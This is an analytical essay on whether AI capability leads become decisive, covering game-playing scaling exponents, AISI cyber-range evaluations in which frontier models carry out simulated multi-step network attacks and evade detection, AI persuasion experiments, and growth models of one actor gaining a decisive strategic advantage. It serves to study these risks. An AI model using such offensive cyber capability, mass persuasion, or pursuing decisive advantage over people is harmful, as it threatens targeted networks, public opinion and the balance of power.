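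Neumann and Gros then trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and Pentago, two games won by getting pieces in a row. They found an m of 0.55 for both. They don't know why compute helps so much more in Hex, but suggest that the type of game or the shape of the networks could explain it. They also calculate an exponent of roughly 0.5 from an earlier study of simulated football players, with training data as the input.

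| Contest, with compute as the capability | m | Score with 10% more | Score with twice as much | Score with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical program, 60 points per doubling | 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 51% | 59% | 78% |
| Jones's toy model | 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| Hex | 1.25 | 53% | 70% | 95% |

In all these games, a 10% lead in compute hardly matters. This is good evidence that comparable resources lead to comparable results, at least for compute in a single game.

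However, the estimate depends on the unit. When compute was plentiful, Neumann and Gros found that strength in Connect Four grew with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) raised to the power 0.88, compared with 0.55 for compute. Both figures describe the same players, but doubling the compute supports a network only about 1.5 times as large, so a given lead in compute corresponds to a smaller lead in parameters. Someone who compared the sizes of the networks would therefore call Connect Four more decisive than someone who compared their compute.

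The exponents also apply only over a limited range. Once Connect Four players came within about ten points of a perfect opponent, more parameters no longer helped, so m fell to almost zero. In Hex, the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold each time the board grows by one row and column, but the rating gain from a given increase in compute stays the same across board sizes, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also notes. A lead in compute is therefore no more decisive in harder games, but it continues to improve the chance of winning up to much higher levels of compute.

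A rival with less training compute can also compensate by using more compute during play. Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in compute during play. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute could thus match the leader by using about 15 times as much compute on each move. This may be practical for one important decision but not for millions of routine ones.

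All these figures rely on the assumption that a single rating can predict every match. Jones notes that the assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, as it did in Corchón's league of three teams.

### Why long tasks magnify small differences

A board game gives both players many chances to recover from a mistake, but some tasks fail if any step fails. If such a task has n steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing it is p^n.

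| Number of steps | 95% reliable per step | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 32 | 19% | 72% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% raises the completion rate on a 32-step task from 19% to 72%. If two systems with these reliabilities attempt the task, and a prize goes to the one that finishes when the other doesn't, the more reliable system is 11 times as likely to win it. If we measure capability by per-step reliability, the edge is only 1.04, and odds of 11 to 1 require an m of 58. But we could also measure capability by the average number of steps between failures, which is 20 for one system and 100 for the other. The edge is then 5, and m is only about 1.5. Two people using different measures could therefore disagree about whether the same two systems were comparable.

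Higher reliability helps most when a task is hard but possible. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds only 25 percentage points to the chance of finishing a 32-step task, because the less reliable system already finishes most of the time. Over 100 steps, the same improvement adds 53 points.

Retrying failed steps reduces the difference between the two systems. If a system notices every failed step and can retry it once, 95% reliability per step becomes 99.75%, and the system completes 32 steps 92% of the time. With the same retries, the 99% system completes them 99.7% of the time. Long tasks are therefore decisive when errors can't be corrected, so a rival that can check its own work may not need to match the leader's reliability on each step.

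### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests advanced AI models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

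If each attempt ended at the first failed step and all steps were equally hard, these averages would imply a reliability of about 95.3% per step for Opus 4.6 and 97.6% for Mythos Preview. That advantage of just over 2% per step would raise the expected completion rate from 22% to 46%. The actual rates were zero and 30%. Ten attempts are too few to draw firm conclusions from the difference, or from the improvement between April and May. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least as much nearly one time in five.

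AISI's other range gives clearer evidence that steps are neither independent nor equally hard. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a simulated attack on an industrial control system with only seven steps. If Mythos Preview had an independent 97.6% chance of completing each step, it would finish 84% of the time. In April it never finished, because it got stuck on one part of the network. The later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A single obstacle can matter more than the number of steps, and a model that overcomes it may move quickly from never finishing to finishing often.

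*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose with the logarithm of the compute used during an attempt, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore brought a similar improvement. A rich actor with a weaker model can make up some of the difference by buying more compute, but the cost of each further improvement rises steeply.

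In December, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, respectively. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, which made the test easier.

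The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol looks much smaller on shorter tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, tested both models on individual challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% and 85% of the time, respectively. A model that succeeds at each task 85% of the time would complete a chain of ten only about 20% of the time, so modest differences like these could produce the all-or-nothing result on Zero Energy. A single obstacle that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't get past could also explain it. Either way, someone who compared the models on individual tasks would have badly underestimated their difference on Zero Energy.

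Even when two models both always succeed, the better one can still cost less to run. Mathur reports a median of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. For the same money, the newer model could make about two and a half times as many attempts, so the question of numbers in Lanchester's equations becomes relevant again.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If failures are equally likely at every point in a task, a follower 4.7 months behind fails twice as often per hour of work as the leading models do.

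| Length of task, relative to what the leader completes 80% of the time | Leader finishes | Follower finishes |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 80% | 64% |
| 4 times as long | 41% | 17% |
| 10 times as long | 11% | 1% |

In cyber tests, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in its later evaluations. AISI's doubling time estimate includes only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so the evidence is most limited for the longest tasks, where the follower's disadvantage should be greatest.

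### Persuasion

In contests of persuasion, a large advantage in speed and volume brings only a moderate advantage in results. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 6,923 people talk by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. In most experiments, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had prepared in advance and could earn cash bonuses.

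Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its effect matched that of debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI also made fewer checkable claims under these limits, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Without the limits, it made about three times as many claims but changed opinions only about 1.4 times as much.

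We can roughly estimate m from the people who opposed a policy at the start. The AI persuaded 48% of them to support it, while the different groups of human persuaders persuaded between 24% and 34%. If we pair one AI conversation with one human conversation and count only the pairs in which exactly one persuader succeeded, the AI wins by between 1.8 and 2.9 to 1, which is about the same as a lead of 100 to 190 Elo points. The AI wrote more than five times as many words per message as the debaters, so m is between about 0.3 and 0.6 if we measure capability in words. This is well below 1, even though the calculation also attributes the effect of speed to message length.

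A voting rule can still turn a modest advantage into a complete victory. Suppose a campaign in an electorate of a million uses AI instead of human persuaders to talk to 10,000 opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the AI's advantage with initial opponents at 16.5 percentage points, which would mean 1,650 extra converts. Each convert adds a vote to one side and removes one from the other, so the margin would move by 3,300 votes, or a third of a percentage point. That would decide only a very close election. The calculation also assumes that people who are persuaded on a policy change their vote accordingly.

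Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, the AI raised donations to a children's charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. These advantages don't accumulate by themselves, although repeated conversations might sustain them.

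Hackenburg and colleagues see reasons to expect both more and less balance of power. Cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals. But if every campaign relies on the same few models, the companies that supply them can decide which positions the models can be used to promote. Power could then become concentrated even if all users had equal access, and comparing the users' capabilities would not reveal it.

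### Tests and opponents who adapt

The value of m for AI systems varies with the input and the task. Compute has an m of about 0.5 in Connect Four and 1.25 in Hex. Message length has an m below 1 in persuasion, while reliability in a long task can have an m above 50. The network tests don't measure an m for conflict, because nobody was defending the network.

AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A real attacker might get only one attempt before the defenders responded. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the Zero Energy results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a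 ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The tests may therefore understate the danger to a poorly run company and overstate it for a well-defended one.

Irregular's evaluation suggests that GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was decisive on an unguarded network, could hardly matter against an active defender. GPT-6 Astra avoided detection 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. An attack that required avoiding detection at five separate points would get through about 4% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 3% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations include active defenders, and AISI plans to add them.

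Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, so an attacker's score against a static network can't show which side would gain more.

Even in board games, test scores can be a poor guide to contest performance. Neumann and Gros found that how closely their networks' predictions matched a perfect solver's answers did not reliably predict how playing strength grew.

The persuasion experiments came closest to testing adaptation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. They were still doing by hand what the AI did much faster, and the rules prevented them from pasting in prepared text. A rival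 campaign could use the AI itself, but no participant heard from both sides, so the experiments don't show how much of the AI's advantage would remain if an equally fast opponent replied.

Board-game programs respond to each other's moves, so their results give the clearest estimates of m. But Jones's programs had finished training before the rated games began, so a program that lost could not train against its opponent and improve before they played again.

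## Growth models and simulations of rival AI powers

An AI developer can use this year's lead to build next year's, which the game-playing programs could not do once their training had finished. The developer's lead can therefore compound, unless rivals copy its advances fast enough.

### How fast a lead compounds

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a simple version of this argument in a December 2025 essay. With economies of scale, an actor with twice a rival's resources makes more than twice the progress. A lead of 2 to 1 might become 2.02 to 1 a year later, and if this continues, the leader eventually has everything. Buterin thinks two forces have held this process back. Large organisations suffer from diseconomies of scale, such as internal conflict, and capability spreads as ideas circulate and people change jobs.

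"Eventually" could be a long time. If the ratio grows from 2 to 2.02 in a year, its logarithm rises by about 1.4%. If the logarithm keeps growing at that rate, the lead reaches 100 to 1 after about 130 years. If the ratio itself grows by 1% a year instead, it takes about 390 years. The table shows how much the time depends on the growth rate.

| Yearly growth in the log of the ratio | Time from 1.1 to 1 until 100 to 1 | Time from 2 to 1 until 100 to 1 |
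|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 270 years | 130 years |
| 10% | 39 years | 19 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 4 years |

Diffusion works against this growth. If rivals copy enough to close 1.5% of the gap each year (again measured in logarithms), the lead in Buterin's example shrinks. Copying at that rate would take 46 years to halve the gap on its own, so even weak diffusion can remove the danger in his example. With growth of 50% a year, copying would have to be fast enough to halve the gap every 17 months on its own just to stop it from widening.

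AI might speed up both research and copying. If both became ten times as fast, the outcome would be the same but come sooner. The balance changes if AI speeds up the leader's growth more than it speeds up copying.

Buterin proposes that governments force more diffusion through common technical standards, rules that make companies share technology, and limits on contracts that stop employees from joining a rival. One objection is that forced sharing reduces the reward for inventing. Suppose a research project costs 100 and earns 60 a year until rivals can copy the result. If copying takes three years, the project earns 180 and is worth doing. If a law requires the company to share after one year, the project earns only 60, so the company doesn't start it. The law therefore narrows the gap partly by slowing the leader, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind the others.

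This objection is weak when leads compound slowly, because a mild rule would then be enough, but it is much stronger when they compound fast. Sharing ideas also does not reduce differences in hardware. According to Segal's Council on Foreign Relations article *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models.) A Chinese company that received every American research paper would still have far fewer chips with which to apply the ideas.

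### Leads measured in time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for an advantage that is enough for an actor to "achieve complete world domination", whether or not it chooses to. People often associate the term with an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody else can keep up.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that steady progress shared among many projects could still give one of them a decisive advantage. Its evidence comes from the Industrial Revolution and later military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo estimates that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the whole world as it was 30 years earlier, with odds of at least 10 to 1. If AI makes progress 10 to 100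 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as those 30. He put the chance that one project would be able to gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo answers the usual objection, that no project can out-innovate everyone else put together, by arguing that it doesn't have to, as long as it can use everyone else's discoveries and keep its own secret. Suppose that one project makes 11 discoveries a year and hides them, while nine rivals make 10 each and publish them. Together the rivals discover about eight times as much, but each gains only the 90 published discoveries a year, while the secretive project gains 101.

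This shows how a project could get ahead, but not that it would get far enough ahead. Kokotajlo later withdrew the claim that such a lead would probably last, because he had confused leads measured in discoveries with leads measured in time. A project that is 300 discoveries ahead has a three-year lead if its rivals gain 100 a year, but a lead of less than four months once they gain 1,000 a year. He estimates that a project needs a three-year lead when progress is ten times as fast, so it would have to increase its hoard of discoveries tenfold by then. That is hard if most of its progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use.

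Secrets also leak, as Britain found when it tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology in the country. Kokotajlo expects an AI company to do better because it has far fewer people to watch than a whole economy. He notes that the Soviet Union took four more years to build an atomic bomb despite having spies in the American project.

Rivals could also form a coalition and shut the leader out of their research. Kokotajlo thinks this would be difficult, because AI research depends on a few talented people working closely together. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. That keeps his definition intact but removes much of the reason to worry about concentration, since a coalition of twenty countries spreads power more widely than one company does.

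### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, describes a route to dominance that needs no attack on anyone. Today, economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that this could end with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can. An economy could then turn output into more AI workers and robots, which produce more output, so larger economies would grow at a faster rate. He represents this with the equation

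Y(t) = Y0 / (1 - k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is output at the start and k sets how much growth rises with size. Suppose that a country with 1 unit of output starts by growing at 3% a year and a country with 1.1 units starts at 3.3%. Their ratio is 1.15 after ten years, 1.29 after twenty and 11 after thirty.

The smaller country stays three years behind the larger one, but that lag matters more and more because by the thirtieth year the larger economy can double in about two months. The equation breaks down soon afterwards, when output becomes infinite, so the ratio between the two economies depends on how long growth can accelerate before land, energy or materials run short. Davidson himself notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth by much.

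Trade is the first obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. If countries trade freely, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each member. The United States has about 25% of world output, so the other countries could trade together and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to avoid this. Davidson thinks the US could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would bring the US to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

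No country can make everything it needs. Without trade, the US, for instance, would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chips. Davidson thinks a leader might accept the losses or decouple gradually. If sudden isolation cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still produce more than half.

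Davidson takes diffusion much more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and it may be impossible to stop them from obtaining a robot and taking it apart. The leader's own companies would also spread its technology by selling it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by helping people abroad use their existing factories. The new robots would then be in Germany, for example, and could build the next generation there. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks a bloc that wants to exclude its ideological opponents, or a small group that has taken over a government, would be the most likely to try.

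A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less diffusion, because once AI systems do the research, few people will know the secrets and human spies will have nobody to befriend. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of months or years could outgrow everyone unless other countries attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a fair answer to worries about leaks, but not to Davidson's point about sales, because a company that keeps its research secret still has a reason to sell the resulting products.

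A bloc that excluded others would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal actors can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Actors who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc, much as rulers in the conquest models keep the peace when they expect one war to lead to another. Davidson doubts that this would restrain a bloc with a strong common ideology or a single country, whose government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

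The leader might also claim resources that nobody yet owns, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If countries took shares of the rest in proportion to their output, their relative positions would stay the same, but a temporary lead could become permanent. A country with 60% of world output would increase its share only if being first let it take more than 60% of the energy, say 90%.

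Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. If it then acquired $1 trillion of machines and factories that could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion for everyone else. He originally expected doubling to take about a year just after AGI, but he has become less sure it would be that slow. A government would have strong reasons to step in long before the nine months were over.

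### A model of two AI blocs

In Davidson's equation, growth depends on a single number, total output. Sytsma's (2026) report for RAND, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, separates the ways one bloc could pull ahead of another. A bloc with a lead of any size has a decisive economic advantage if feedback in the economy keeps widening that lead, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time by any means open to it.

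The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap, x, measures how productive each bloc's technology is. The deployment gap, z, measures how much AI labour each bloc uses in its economy, and the hardware gap, h, measures how much it could run. Each is the logarithm of a ratio, so a value of 0.1 means that the leader is about 10% ahead, and 4.6 means 100 to 1. After any initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year by

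dx/dt = λx × x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = λz × z + ρ × x - τ × max(z - h, 0)

dh/dt = λh × h + μ × y

where y is the gap in income per person. The three λs describe what each gap does if nothing else affects it. A negative value means that it closes through copying and catch-up. With λx at -0.14, for example, the technology gap would halve in about five years. If λx is positive, better technology helps the leader improve its technology faster, as in an intelligence explosion.

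The other terms connect the gaps. A bloc learns how to improve AI by using it widely (β), and better AI is worth using more widely (ρ). Income pays for hardware (μ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, it learns nothing from the excess, and τ pulls its deployment back towards what the hardware allows. When investment responds quickly, the income gap is x + z, or x + h if hardware is the limit.

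Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that both the technology and deployment gaps would close on their own. A deployment gap of z can sustain a technology gap of β × z / |λx|, since at that point learning adds as much as copying removes. In the same way, a technology gap of x can sustain a deployment gap of ρ × x / |λz|. Going once round this loop therefore multiplies a gap by

β × ρ / (λx × λz)

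When β × ρ is greater than λx × λz, each gap widens the other and both keep growing. The leader then pulls away, even though AI does not improve itself and rivals eventually copy everything. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

Scarce hardware changes the condition but does not guarantee balance. Each bloc's learning then depends on how much AI it can run, which depends on how much it has invested. When both gaps would otherwise close, the leader still pulls away if β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader if its higher income lets it buy more chips.

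### The scaling wall and the flywheel

Sytsma works through several sets of illustrative values. In the "scaling wall" case, progress at the frontier is hard and followers catch up easily. All three λs are -0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The loop multiplies a gap by only 0.08. If the leader starts 10% ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, its income is 21% higher at first but only about 2% higher after ten years.

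In the flywheel case, all three λs are -0.2, so the gaps still close quite fast on their own. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so the loop multiplies a gap by about 20. With unlimited hardware, the same 10% leads would produce a 100-fold income gap in less than five years.

But hardware is limited, and the leader soon wants to use more AI than it can run. Its advantage then grows only as fast as it can turn income into chips. With μ at 0.1, the income gap is about threefold after ten years and reaches 100-fold after about 19. A follower would have much longer to respond than the flywheel condition alone suggests.

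How soon hardware becomes the limit depends on how far apart the blocs start. By Segal's figures, American hardware is about five times China's, so the United States could widen its deployment lead for some time before chips held it back, although the hardware gap might be closing meanwhile. If income had no effect on investment, that gap would halve in two to seven years within Sytsma's range for λh.

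### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Gaps close | Gaps widen, income gap below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
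|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Depending on the combination, the gaps closed in 20% to 24% of runs, and the income gap reached 100-fold in 39% to 62%. The three-month rows are the most relevant to actors with comparable tools, because the average head start there makes each of the three gaps only about 13% before feedback widens it. Even so, more than a third of these runs ended in a 100-fold income gap.

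A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how often the gaps closed. This result comes more from the equations than from anything specific to AI, because in a linear system the parameters alone determine whether a small gap grows, and starting further ahead only saves the leader time.

The divergence in the middle-column runs was often modest. After 20 years, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. These pairs fail the stability condition because the gap is on course to widen, but someone who lived through those two decades might well have called them balanced.

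To reach a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Using another growth model, RAND estimated that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. A country with that advantage for 20 years would only about double its income relative to a rival, far short of a 100-fold gap.

### Where the 100-fold gaps come from

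λx was positive in 1,942 (96%) of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma drew λx evenly between -0.30 and 0.50, so technology was self-reinforcing in 62.5% of all draws, and the headline figure depends heavily on this choice. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and some 78% of them reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 82, or about 5%, of the other 1,500 or so. We can use these two rates to estimate what the simulations would have shown with a different distribution of λx.

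| Share of draws with self-reinforcing technology | Runs that reach a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% |

The simulations show what follows if technology reinforces itself, but they don't show whether it will. For a reader who thinks self-reinforcing technology is unlikely, the model is therefore evidence that extreme gaps are unlikely too.

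The upper limit for λx is also hard to justify. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research could speed up software progress about fourfold. After discounting the part that doesn't affect productivity and the part that rivals copy, Sytsma finds that the leader gains about 0.53 a year in log terms, and rounds this down to 0.5. But that figure is how fast a bloc with automated research pulls away from one without it, whereas λx in the equation is a rate per unit of existing gap. The two agree only when the leader is already about 2.7 times as advanced. Once the follower also automates its research, the original estimate gives no reason to expect the gap to widen, but a λx of 0.5 still doubles it about every 17 months.

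There is just as little evidence on the flywheel. Nobody has measured β or ρ, so Sytsma drew both evenly between 0 and 1. In those ranges, about 86% of the draws with negative λx satisfy the flywheel condition. Yet of the 82 runs that reached a 100-fold gap without self-reinforcing technology, only two did so through the flywheel alone, and the other 80 did so by reinvesting income in hardware. The follower's main protection in these runs was the time it takes to build data centres and chip factories, not diffusion.

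The leading AI company has changed often, and the gaps between companies have narrowed since 2024, which suggests that λx has not been strongly positive so far. But companies in the same country may copy each other faster than rival blocs do, and self-reinforcement might begin only once AI can do most of the research.

### Can the follower intervene?

Sytsma also took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap and let the follower intervene when the leader's income was five times the follower's. One intervention, "full-stack denial", combines controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the supply chains the leader needs in order to expand. Another, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases.

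| Intervention | 100-fold gaps avoided, λx positive | 100-fold gaps avoided, λx negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a leader that depends on reinvestment because it weakens several parts of the reinvestment loop at once. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs, but the difference between the columns is far too large to be chance. When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it still delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. Acting earlier also helps. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial avoided about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower acted early.

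The poor results in the left-hand column are partly due to the assumed size of denial's effect. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so λx becomes negative only if it starts below 0.06, and the sampled values go up to 0.50. If a ban on chip sales slowed the leader's AI research much more than this, denial would look far better. Sytsma had no measurements to base the size of the effect on.

It is also unclear how the follower would impose such a policy. When the intervention begins, the follower has a fifth of the leader's income, and it may control few of the supplies that the leader needs. Today the United States and its allies are best placed to restrict chips, but they are ahead, so the same policy would widen the gap if they imposed it.

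### What the model leaves out

In real economies, catching up tends to get easier as the gap grows, because there is more to copy. Sytsma's equations leave this out by keeping λx constant. Suppose that λx is 0.1 but copying also removes 0.1 × x² from the gap each year. The gap then stops growing at x = 1, where the leader is 2.7 times as advanced. With λx at 0.5 and the same copying, it stops at x = 5, where the leader is about 150 times as advanced. Sytsma acknowledges that stronger catch-up would lead to a finite gap instead of endless divergence, but expects that gap to be very large. These two cases show that its size depends on numbers nobody has measured.

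The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its developers keep control of it. If people remain necessary for some work, deploying more AI adds less to output and the feedback is weaker. Sytsma finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible in that case.

The model has only two blocs, a leader and a follower, so followers can't combine. In Davidson's argument, a leader with less than half of world output loses to everyone else trading together, and in the conquest models, a defensive alliance can protect members who would otherwise fall one at a time. A model with one follower can't represent either response, or what would happen if the leader's allies grew uneasy and began to share technology with the other side.

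Sytsma distinguishes a decisive economic advantage from the ability to coerce. A bloc with a hundredth of its rival's income per person may still have nuclear weapons, or enough people to make an occupation hopeless. How much protection this gives depends on the decisiveness of the contest, m. If all that income became capability, a bloc with a 100-fold edge would win 99.99% of the time at m = 2 and 80% of the time at m = 0.3, the highest value consistent with the record of very unequal wars between 1900 and 1949.

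The follower may also grow richer while it falls behind. If its income rises by 3% a year and the leader's by about 30%, the leader is 100 times as rich after 20 years, but the follower's own income has risen by 80%. Its people would be better off, but their continued independence might depend on the leader's restraint.
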